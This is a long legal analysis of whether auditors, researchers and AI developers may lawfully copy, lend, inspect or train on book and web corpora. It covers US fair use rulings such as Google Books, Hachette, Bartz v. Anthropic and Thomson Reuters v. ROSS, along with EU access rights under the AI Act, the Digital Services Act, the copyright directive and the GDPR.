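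Google showed users more than HathiTrust did. In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), the Second Circuit considered a search engine built on more than 20 million scanned books. It showed up to three "snippets" for each search term, each usually an eighth of a page. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, and showed no snippets from books such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines might be all a reader needed. Researchers working for the authors searched for weeks and never recovered as much as 16% of a book, mostly in scattered pieces. The court held that the search and the snippets were fair use, despite Google's commercial motives, but warned that a continuous block of 16% would raise "a very different question".

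The *Hachette* judgment did not restrict this kind of copying. The publishers did not challenge the Archive's use of scans to search books, show short excerpts or support text mining. Koeltl added that the Archive could still use its scans in the ways the two earlier decisions allowed.

### An auditor who only computes

The rest of this analysis is inference. An auditor who runs a program over a corpus and takes away only counts or yes-or-no answers has the best claim to fair use, because the purpose is to learn about the collection and the results do not replace any work in it. HathiTrust reads its 2014 victory as covering text mining in general. That decision dealt with search, but the 2015 opinion also described with approval a Google tool that charts how often words appear over time. An auditor's count of leaked test questions is similar information.

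Charging a fee would probably not defeat the fair use claim, given that Google won. The works in a corpus are mostly protected, but the second factor matters little when the purpose is transformative. The auditor's program may need to read every document, which justifies using whole works. A separate copy for a custodian is harder to justify if the auditor could run the same program on the developer's machines, because the court asks whether the copying was reasonably necessary. The custodian could answer that an independent audit requires a copy the developer cannot alter.

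There would be no need to count copies, since the auditor is not reading them in place of a customer. Security would matter more, because the court in the Google case said that unreasonably exposing books to piracy could undermine an otherwise good fair use defense.

In the earlier cases, HathiTrust and Google scanned books that libraries held, but AI developers have trained on collections such as Books3, which apparently came from an unauthorized source. This difference could cause trouble, but none of the library cases shows whether it would affect an auditor who had no part in collecting the data. Lawsuits over AI training, such as *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross*, concern copies that developers made for themselves.

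### An auditor who reads passages

Short extracts around a search result resemble Google's snippets. The court gave the example of someone searching for books about Einstein's theories, who would want to know if "Einstein" in one book was the author's cat. An auditor needs context for the same reason, as the references to the wrong Queen Elizabeth in the ROOTS corpus showed. But the ROOTS search tool displayed up to 128 words at a time, while a Google snippet was an eighth of a page, or about 50 words on a 400-word page. A custodian who wanted to stay close to the Google ruling would use shorter extracts and permanently block part of each work.

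Random samples are less certain to be fair use, because the auditor opens complete documents and may read a whole news article or poem in a minute. A rightsholder could cite the TVEyes ruling, in which a service that showed clients nearly everything they wanted to see lost despite its research purpose. The auditor could reasonably reply that nobody would study a thousand randomly chosen documents as a substitute for buying any of them. The auditor could add that the third factor mainly concerns how much text reaches the public, which does not include one person bound by a confidentiality agreement. A court might well accept this, but it would be going beyond what the Google decision approved.

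The claim is weakest if auditors can choose a book and read it from beginning to end. They would then be using it much as the Archive's borrowers did, and admitting only one auditor at a time would be no defense in the Second Circuit. Few audit questions require reading a whole book. For example, an auditor can check whether a novel is in the corpus by searching for several sentences from it.

### A researcher who receives a full copy

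The closest precedent for sending out complete texts is part of the Google case. Google let each participating library download scans of the books it had submitted, and libraries downloaded at least 2.7 million. The plaintiffs called this an infringement and a security risk. The court disagreed, because the libraries planned to use the scans for lawful searching and had promised in their contracts to obey copyright law and keep the files from the public. The mere possibility that a library would break its promise did not make Google liable.

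A custodian could ask a researcher to sign a similar contract that permitted computation and prohibited reading or sharing the text. But Google gave each library scans only of books from its own collection. A researcher who borrowed a corpus would probably own few of the works in it, and a court might treat the two transfers differently. Owning the print copies may help here, although it did not help the Archive, because a library that owned the books could have had them scanned for the same searches.

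Security also becomes harder to prove with every copy that leaves the custodian. HathiTrust could tell the court who had keys to its servers. A custodian who sent the same files to 20 universities would have to vouch for the security of all 20. If the researcher can do the work on the custodian's machines, sending a full copy adds legal risk for little benefit.

### Where lending whole texts might still be lawful

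*Hachette* binds federal courts only in the Second Circuit's three states, and other appeals courts could disagree. In a 2023 case about technical standards, the D.C. Circuit was more willing to count a lack of evidence of harm against copyright owners. It allowed a nonprofit to offer free online copies of standards that governments had written into law, and noted that after 15 years the standards' publishers still could not quantify any harm. The Second Circuit distinguished that case because standards, unlike novels, go out of date, and their users often need to buy the latest version. A lender elsewhere might therefore benefit from good sales data, but the standards case is not a close match for book lending. A national online service could still be sued in New York.

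A lender has a stronger case for books with no e-book on sale. The injunction does not cover them, and the lender could argue that the scans harm no digital market, as with books for print-disabled readers. But people would still borrow the scans to read, so the first factor would probably favor the publisher, and courts also consider markets that are likely to develop. A publisher could release an e-book at any time, so a cautious custodian would have to check regularly and withdraw the scan if an e-book appeared.

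Showing one auditor an ordinary page from the open web seems less harmful than lending a scanned novel, because the page's owner has made something like an invitation to read it for free. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programs at home and watch them later, partly because broadcasters had already invited them to watch for free. The Second Circuit said publishers had never invited anyone to read their books free from an unlicensed library. The argument for showing the web page is weaker if its owner has since taken it down or put it behind a paywall.

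If lending a scan turns out to infringe copyright, the damages can depend on the type of custodian. Copyright owners can often claim statutory damages without proving actual loss. Courts must waive these for a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution that copied a work with reasonable grounds for believing its use was fair. After *Hachette*, a library would struggle to show such grounds for lending a scan of a current bestseller, but it might succeed with an out-of-print book that has no e-book. A commercial custodian could not rely on this protection.

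## Checking whether a developer may train on a lawfully held copy

A developer that trains a model on books makes more copies than the Internet Archive did, but nobody reads those copies instead of buying the book, so *Hachette* does not settle whether training is lawful. By late October 2026, two federal trial judges in California had held that training a language model on books was fair use. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia had ruled against a company that trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material, and a judge in New York was considering the suits against OpenAI.

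None of these cases involved a copy borrowed from a library, but the judges' reasons suggest that where a developer gets its books matters a good deal, and that counting copies matters only in one narrow situation.

### What Anthropic copied

Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections, including Books3. It later became concerned about the legal risk, and in 2024 hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source of books. He asked major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse.

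Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The company put the pirated files and the scans into an internal library that it planned to keep forever, and engineers copied selections from it to train models.

Anthropic wanted Alsup to treat all this copying as a single use, training. He divided it into three uses, and either his conclusion or his reason for it was different for each.

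Alsup held that the training copies were fair use. He called their purpose highly transformative because the models learned from books to produce something different, much as an aspiring writer does. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorized books almost word for word. But the authors suing Anthropic did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing passage, and Anthropic ran software that filtered what users saw. Alsup compared this filtering to Google's limits on snippets and said that infringing output would make it a different case. He found it reasonable to copy whole books because training needs billions of words, even if Anthropic could have managed without any particular book.

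The authors claimed two kinds of market harm. They expected AI models to produce a flood of competing works, and Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. They also said they were losing license fees for training. Alsup accepted that a market for such licenses could develop but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to that market.

### Replacing a printed book with a scan

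Alsup allowed the scans of purchased books for a separate reason, which is the closest any US ruling on AI has come to the logic of CDL. Anthropic owned each printed book and was entitled to keep it. The company destroyed the paper when it made the scan, so the number of copies stayed the same. "One replaced the other," Alsup wrote. The scan was easier to store and search, and he held that this change of format was fair use whether or not Anthropic later trained a model on the book.

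Alsup also rejected the argument that publishers are entitled to revenue from each format, although that argument had succeeded against the Internet Archive. He accepted that authors might have charged Anthropic more for digital copies, but said copyright does not include a right to divide the market and charge different prices for the same book.

Courts in New York might not accept this reasoning, because the Second Circuit treated the Internet Archive's scans as derivative works. Alsup thought a scan that adds and removes nothing is not a derivative work, and the authors suing Anthropic had not claimed that it was. ReDigi also lost in the Second Circuit, even though its software left only one copy of each file. A developer could answer that ReDigi transferred files to new owners, while Anthropic kept its scans.

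That difference is also why Alsup's ruling does not cover lending. He stressed several times that Anthropic had not shown, shared or sold the scans outside the company. A library that sends a scan to a developer distributes it and makes another copy on the developer's machine. Alsup said authors could still sue over any copies that spread from Anthropic's library this way. A CDL library also keeps the printed book, so scanning leaves it with two copies.

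Alsup also did not require anything like one reader at a time. Hundreds of engineers could open the files, and Anthropic said it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made during training. The one-for-one rule applied only to the stored copy. Alsup held that the training copies were lawful because of their purpose. He declined to rule on copies that engineers had made for other purposes because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them.

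A library could get closer to the facts of the case Alsup decided by destroying its printed books after scanning them, but few would want to, and AI companies have already drawn complaints for doing so. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) cites an Axios report from August 21, 2026, headlined "FTC Urged to Investigate AI Firms for Destroying Books". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law, so an investigation would not decide whether the scanning was fair use.

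### Pirated copies and the $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic lost on the pirated books. It argued that training excused the downloads, but Judge Alsup found that the company had kept the files, including those of books it had decided never to train on, for any use that might come up. The files replaced copies Anthropic could have bought, and all four fair use factors counted against it. Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book on sale, even to train on it at once and then delete it, though he did not need to decide that. Buying the same book later would not undo the infringement but might reduce the damages.

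Anthropic argued that it could have obtained the books without paying the authors anything, by buying used copies or by borrowing from a library willing to lend its books for scanning, as Google had. Alsup answered that it had done neither, so he never ruled on library loans. His comments on Google are mildly encouraging for such loans. He noted that Google's partner libraries already held authorized copies, that everyone involved put the scans directly to a fair use, and that Google and the libraries went to great lengths to keep the files secure. Anthropic's library, by contrast, had no internal controls on access.

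Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated books, but Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Mills calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, which is misleading because Alsup had already held that the training was fair, and Anthropic paid because of how it got the books. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's order, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

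### Competition from AI-written books

Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court disagreed with part of that ruling two days later. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria also considered the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he thought market harm would defeat fair use in many other cases.

He considered three ways in which training might hurt authors:

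- **Reproduction.** A model could give users the text of a book. Tests designed to extract the authors' writing from Llama produced no more than about 50 words at a time, so this argument failed.
- **Lost license fees.** Chhabria called this circular, as Alsup in effect had, because every fair use deprives the owner of a fee the user might otherwise have paid.
- **Market dilution.** A model could help people produce so many competing books that human authors sell fewer, even if none of the new books copies an old one. Chhabria thought this could be a winning argument, especially for genres such as romance and spy fiction.

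Chhabria found Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren unconvincing, because no pupil can produce as many books as an AI model can. But the authors had barely argued market dilution and had no real evidence of it, while Meta had offered evidence that its copying did no harm. Chhabria emphasized that his decision affected only these 13 authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

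Market dilution is a problem for any lending scheme because the harm comes from what the model produces. A model trained on borrowed books would compete with authors just as much as one trained on pirated copies of the same books. Lending can therefore resolve objections to how a developer obtained the books, but not objections to market dilution.

The two judges also disagreed about how much the source of a copy matters. Alsup treated building a pirated library as a separate use from training, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training. Chhabria did not yet decide a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them. Under his approach, a developer gains less from a lawful source because an unlawful one does less damage to its defense.

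### The Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross*

The first appeals court decision on AI training and fair use came from the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from opinions, which are not under copyright. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes.

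Judge Stephanos Bibas held in 2025 that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and the Third Circuit affirmed his order on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose while hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched to it. According to the opinion, ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it returned existing passages rather than writing new ones.

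Mills reports a much broader rule, that AI training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. The court's summary of its holding relies on the similar purpose and the direct competition, and does not mention licensing. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Bibas did count harm to Thomson Reuters's ability to sell its data for training, and that ROSS had not shown there was no potential market for it. But an appeals court can affirm an order without adopting every reason behind it.

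Commentators already disagree about how far *Ross* reaches. Madigan (2026) states the Copyright Alliance's view in the title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Dave Hansen's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), published by Authors Alliance, calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says that lawyers expect pending AI cases to test the decision's reasoning almost immediately.

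There are good reasons to read *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* narrowly. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that ROSS competed more directly with its source. Alsup had distinguished Bibas's ruling because ROSS's system was not generative. That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that Bibas never explained why it should matter whether a system is generative, or dealt with comparable tools such as plagiarism detectors.

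For a library, the competition between ROSS and Thomson Reuters is probably the more useful warning. ROSS was using the headnotes to build a rival to a product Thomson Reuters already sold, and Thomson Reuters had used them to train its own AI search function. A custodian that lent a legal encyclopedia or a medical database to a company building a competing reference tool would risk a similar result, even if the tool wrote fresh answers. A collection of old novels raises this problem less directly. A cautious custodian could leave reference works out of the loan, much as Google showed no snippets from dictionaries.

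### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The next major ruling should come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, whose court received about a dozen similar cases against OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2025. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times*, other news publishers and a proposed class of authors. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and he had not ruled by mid-November. Sag notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that this will be the first ruling in the Second Circuit on training language models, so Stein will have to follow that court's decisions on Google, HathiTrust and the Internet Archive.

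On November 6 Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and groups outside the case. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Authors Alliance, Public Knowledge, the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries among OpenAI's supporters. The two library associations' members include the institutions most likely to lend books for training. Publishers' and writers' groups mostly support the plaintiffs. According to Sag's *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the US Justice Department told the court on September 1 that training is generally fair use.

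The Copyright Alliance argues in its brief that training is not transformative and that even a transformative purpose would not decide the case. It says licensing markets for training already exist, citing deals such as the one between *The New York Times* and Amazon. It also wants Stein to count the knowing use of pirated material heavily against OpenAI.

Sag, a law professor at Emory University, formally supports neither side but considers training highly transformative. He argues that licensing everything on the internet is impossible, because finding and paying every owner would usually cost more than the permission is worth. In his view, deals with large publishers show that companies will pay for access to valuable collections, which is different from a market for permission to train on everything.

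Sag does not think fair use always requires a lawful source, and he rejects Alsup's decision to treat acquiring books as a separate use, at least when the acquisition is part of training. But he accepts that taking books from a pirate library can count against a developer under the fourth factor if it bypassed a real market for lawful access. Publishers generally did not sell digital collections for training when OpenAI acquired its books, so Stein would have to decide whether buying and scanning millions of printed books was a reasonable alternative. Anthropic's later purchases suggest that this was at least possible for a company with enough money.

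Sag's approach would help a developer that borrowed from a library, but perhaps less over time. Publishers are beginning to license books for AI use, and the Copyright Alliance cites an August 2026 report of one such partnership involving Princeton University Press. If publishers sell ready-made training collections, they could argue that a developer who borrows the same books for free is also bypassing a market for access. The developer could reply that libraries have always offered lawful access without charging for each use. *Hachette* rejected a similar argument, but that case concerned books lent for reading rather than for AI training.

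### A commercial developer training on a library's copy

No US court appears to have ruled on this arrangement, so its legality has to be inferred one step at a time. The library would have to justify scanning its books, which is easiest if it already has lawful scans made for search. Someone would then have to justify giving the developer access, and the developer would have to justify training on the scans.

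Training has the most support of any step, from both Judges Alsup and Chhabria. A developer would have the best chance if it borrowed books for a particular training run, kept them secure, stopped its model from reproducing them and did not keep the files for unspecified future projects. A commercial motive would count against it somewhat, but Google and Anthropic both won despite theirs.

Access to the copy is the weak point in the developer's case. Alsup's replacement argument does not apply, because the library keeps its own copy. The transfers to libraries in the Google case offer little support either, because the developer never owned the books. The developer would have to argue that the transfer is a necessary part of a transformative use. It would have a stronger argument if it trained on the library's machines, but the library would need enough computing power.

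Even then, a large company has little legal reason to borrow books it could buy. If it bought and destructively scanned them, it could rely directly on Alsup's ruling. Borrowing would save money but is legally untested. A loan makes more sense for rare and out-of-print books the company cannot buy in quantity, and for these there is also less of a market to bypass.

### A nonprofit researcher training on the same copy

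A university researcher has a better case on most points. The use is noncommercial, and a researcher studying how models learn from books is unlikely to compete with the books' authors. Few academic groups could afford to buy and scan millions of volumes, so Sag's question about a reasonable alternative should be easier to answer. If a court found infringement, the waiver of statutory damages for nonprofit institutions might protect the university.

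Market harm depends largely on whether the researcher releases the model. If the researcher keeps it in the laboratory and publishes only findings, an author can point to almost no market harm. If the researcher releases the model publicly, others can use it to write competing books, and Chhabria's concern about dilution applies again. A company might also build a product on the released model without paying to acquire any books itself. A library's loan agreement could let the researcher publish results but require separate permission to release the model.

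The owned-to-loaned ratio would do little to help either borrower. Letting only one developer at a time train on a book would not make the training more transformative or reduce the number of competing books the model could produce. The limit might help a library argue that it is not giving the whole industry a free substitute for paid collections, but in none of these rulings did the court give a library credit for limiting its loans this way.

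## Finding a right of access that does not depend on lending

An auditor with a legal right to see a corpus would not need to persuade a court that borrowing it was fair use. The European Union has created several rights of this kind, mostly for regulators and the experts they appoint. Other laws only permit copying, which helps people who already have lawful access to the material but does not require a developer to give anyone access.

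| Law | Who benefits | What they may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Regulators and approved testing organizations | Examine training, validation and testing data | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Demand information and examine the model | August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | Study data held by the largest online platforms | October 2025 |
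| EU copyright directive of 2019 | Research bodies and, on narrower terms, everyone else | Copy works for text mining | June 2021 |
| US exemption on digital locks | University researchers | Mine another university's corpus remotely | October 2024 |

### Training data behind high-risk systems

The AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, such as software that identifies faces or screens job applicants. Some of these systems need a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organization that a national government has approved. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, which sets out the certification procedure, gives a notified body "full access" to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its work requires. (Developers use validation data to tune a system before its final test.) Access can be remote, through an API or a similar tool, with security safeguards.

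Under this procedure, a notified body gets access to the data before the model. It may examine the trained model only if every other reasonable check has proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for asking. Auditors of general-purpose models, by contrast, can usually query the model but not see the corpus. Findings about the data also have consequences under the procedure, because a developer whose data fails the legal requirements must retrain the system before applying again.

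Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products already on sale, have the same access to data under the European Commission's *Article 74*. They can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess the system and have found the data and documentation insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential.

Developers do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, moved the starting date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The stated reason is delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

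Even then, few systems will go to a notified body. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessment. In the other seven, which include education, employment and law enforcement, developers assess their own systems under the Act's *Article 43*. Developers of biometric systems can usually do the same if they follow the official standards in full. AI in a medical device or another regulated product goes to a notified body only if the law on that product requires an outside assessment. For most high-risk systems, then, a regulator will be the only outsider with a right to inspect the data, and it may never use that right.

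When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office generally takes over from national regulators. The Omnibus lets the office demand the same data sets, enter business premises, copy records and order a company to preserve data. The office can also appoint independent auditors, so an external auditor might get access to the data this way. However, the office may use the information only to enforce the Act, so an auditor could not reuse the data for unrelated research.

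These rights cover data used to develop a high-risk system, but it is unclear whether any of them extend to the corpus used to train a general-purpose model. If a company turns its language model into a recruitment tool, a regulator could argue that the original corpus was used to develop the tool. The company could reply that only the data it used to adapt the model counts. The regulator's reading fits the words "full access" better, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

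### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has separate powers over the companies that make general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request a company's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The power to evaluate models has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

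The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect eight days later. The Commission may ask for access to the model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. It may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The list is open-ended but does not mention training data, and a corpus is not obviously part of a model. The power to request "any additional information" may be more useful. For example, the Commission might need search results or samples from a corpus to check whether a company has followed its copyright policy. That is an inference from the wording, and a company could contest it.

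Under one of the rules, the Commission can require a company to turn off any logging of the Commission's use of the model, which would help an evaluator keep test questions secret. A private evaluator has to negotiate for the same protection.

The experts must be independent of the companies. The Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. It also checks the experts' security arrangements, and the company under evaluation can object to an appointment. A custodian could apply similar checks to borrowers. But under these rules nobody can apply for access to a particular model, and experts have to wait for the Commission to appoint them.

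### Public summaries of training data

Since August 2, 2025, companies that release general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the models' training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market by that date in 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives the stated aim as increasing transparency and helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

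The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the required template. A company has to list its data sources, including public and private datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data, and explain how it removed illegal content. For web pages, it must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content collected, with a lower requirement for small companies. A novelist could learn that a model was trained on a particular website, but not whether the training data included a particular novel.

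California has a comparable law, AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets since January 1, 2026. Neither law requires developers to give access to the data, so members of the public have no right to check a summary against it.

### How researchers apply for platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has a more developed application process. It covers "very large" online platforms and search engines, those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can apply for non-public data to study the risks these services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

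A public regulator, called a digital services coordinator, decides whether to approve the application. The coordinator responsible for the platform is the one in the country where the company has its European base, which is often Ireland. Applicants have to show that they:

- belong to a research organization and are independent of commercial interests;
- have disclosed who is funding the work;
- can protect personal data and keep confidential information secure;
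- need the data they are asking for, in proportion to the purpose of the research;
- will publish their results free of charge.

The coordinator normally has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request that specifies the data, the deadline and the method of access, such as a secure computing environment. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must also propose another way to meet the researcher's need. The coordinator makes the final decision.

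A custodian of AI data could copy most of this. The company does not choose its examiners, but it can object on specific grounds. The main drawback is speed, since 80 working days is about four months and the evaluations before a model launch may last only a week or two. The Commission has enforced a related right of access to public data. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

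Article 40 was not written for training corpora, and it applies to an AI company only if one of its services has been designated. Even then, applicants would have to explain why seeing the corpus would help them study a risk the service poses to people in the EU.

### Text mining under the EU copyright directive

European copyright law has no general equivalent of fair use. The 2019 directive instead contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections. Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, including libraries, copy works for scientific research if they already have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies in secure storage to verify results. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and a contract that forbids this use is unenforceable.

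Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for text mining, but they can keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, using machine-readable means for online works. Article 53 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, which implies that Article 4 covers at least some AI training. A commercial developer in the EU can therefore train on many works without permission, but a large publisher can withhold its whole catalog by opting out.

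Neither article gives a researcher a right to enter a developer's premises or see its corpus. Both excuse copying but not sharing the copies. A university that assembles a corpus under Article 3 may mine it but needs another legal basis to lend it.

Section 60d of the German Copyright Act provides a right of access that does not depend on lending. It lets noncommercial researchers share text-mining copies with a defined group for joint research, or with individual outsiders who are checking the quality of the research. They must end the access when the joint work or the check is finished. This arrangement resembles a library loan because it has a known borrower, a stated purpose and an end date, but it does not require anyone to count copies. An academic auditor could use it to check another university's claims about a model. The section would not force a company to cooperate, and its noncommercial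 requirement would exclude many developers.

### One university's corpus, another university's researcher

A United States rule comes closer still to lending a whole corpus. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act generally prohibits breaking digital locks, such as the encryption on an e-book, even for lawful uses of the text. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption, published in the Federal Register (2024), lets university researchers remove the locks from e-books and films to mine them for research and teaching.

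The university must own a lawfully acquired copy of each work or hold a license with no time limit. It must protect the corpus at least as well as its own highly confidential information, unless copyright owners and universities have agreed on other measures. Researchers may look at the text for research, such as annotating it, but not to enjoy the books. A copyright owner who reasonably believes that a work is in the corpus can ask how the university protects it.

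Until 2024, outside researchers could use such a corpus only to collaborate on the original project or replicate it. They can now pursue their own projects if they belong to a nonprofit university and log in over a secure connection. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) points out that the researcher's university does not have to own any of the books. But the host may give access only through login credentials, and may not send out a copy of the corpus or let researchers download the works.

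Suppose one university buys 50,000 e-books, removes their digital locks and stores the text on its own servers. Under the exemption, several researchers at a small college could run programs on the collection at once without buying any of the books. CDL, by contrast, limits how many people can read a book at once but sends each reader the whole book.

Under the same regulation, libraries and archives may give remote users access to old software that is no longer reasonably available to buy, but only to one user at a time for each copy they own. The loan must be for a limited time, and the institution must have no notice that the user has a purpose other than private study, scholarship or research. In 2024, preservation groups asked for the one-user limit to be removed, but the Copyright Office kept it. US regulation therefore applies something very like the owned-to-loaned ratio to software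 that people use in full, but not to books that researchers only mine. The fair use rulings on libraries make a similar distinction between reading and computation.

As a basis for access to AI data, the text-mining exemption has several gaps:

- **It covers only universities.** AI companies, audit firms and research nonprofits cannot host a corpus under it, and their staff can be visitors only if they are also affiliated with a university.
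- **It excludes some material.** A host may not unlock a compilation made specifically for text mining, which would probably rule out many commercial training collections.
- **It removes only one legal obstacle.** Breaking the lock becomes lawful, but the research must still be fair use or otherwise avoid infringement.
- **It does not define text and data mining.** Counting words clearly qualifies, while training a language model is open to argument.

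Publishers and film studios opposed the 2024 change, warning that it could lead to many infringing uses. The Copyright Office responded mainly by prohibiting downloads. A custodian with scans of printed books has no digital locks to break, so it does not need the exemption. The custodian can still cite the rule as evidence that the Copyright Office thinks remote mining by outsiders can be lawful, though a court would not have to agree.

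The exemption also expires. The U.S. Copyright Office is reviewing all current exemptions, and those it renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Authors Alliance and Library Copyright Alliance have petitioned to renew this one, and the Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28, 2026. A custodian should not build a permanent service on this exemption alone.

In 2024, the Copyright Office refused a separate exemption that would have helped auditors more directly by letting researchers bypass safeguards on AI systems to test them for bias and other harmful output. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the researchers' request. The Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' real difficulty was the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not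 change. An exemption would also do little for researchers who want to study a closed corpus, because they cannot reach the files whose safeguards it would let them bypass.

### Personal data

Buying a book gives a custodian no rights over the personal information in it. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly anything a custodian or borrower does with personal data, including storing it, searching it and reading it on a screen. The custodian and the borrower each need a legal basis for what they do. The Digital Omnibus confirms that EU privacy law still applies to data handled under the AI Act.

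Sensitive information, such as a person's ethnicity or health, is harder to lend. The Omnibus lets developers use it to find and correct bias in an AI system if other data is not adequate. But they may not give any other party access to it, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. It is unclear how this ban on access fits with a notified body's full access to training data. An auditor with no statutory right of access should assume that the ban applies and ask the developer to run the test and report the result.

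Article 58 of the GDPR also gives data protection authorities the right to obtain from a company all the personal data and information they need. This power is not limited to high-risk systems and has applied since 2018, so it may be the clearest existing right to inspect a general-purpose corpus in the EU. Only the authorities have it, and they can use it only to enforce privacy law. They could investigate whether a developer had removed medical records as it claimed, but not whether a test had leaked into the corpus.

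### Contracts and trade secrets

*Restricting Innovation* (Samberg and Hansen, 2024) describes how publishers restrict AI use in contracts for scholarly works as well as e-books. In the EU, Article 3 makes such terms unenforceable against research organizations, but Article 4 gives companies no equivalent protection. The United States has no general rule of this kind, so a custodian there would have to read each license before adding a work to the corpus.

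Trade secrets are a problem mainly when the custodian or auditor examines a developer's own corpus. European law tends to protect them with confidentiality duties rather than by barring all access. For instance, when the independent scientific panel that advises the AI Office wants information from a company, the office weighs the panel's need against the company's trade secrets, according to SpringLex's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025).

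The Commission's 2026 regulation also deals with people who might carry know-how from one company to another. A company facing a fine can send lawyers and technical experts to examine confidential documents in the Commission's file. The company must name them in advance, and they cannot be its employees. They must tell the Commission if, within three years of the investigation, they take a job with the company or another business in the same market. A custodian could put a similar clause in a loan agreement to make misuse easier to notice.

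### Material that is illegal to possess

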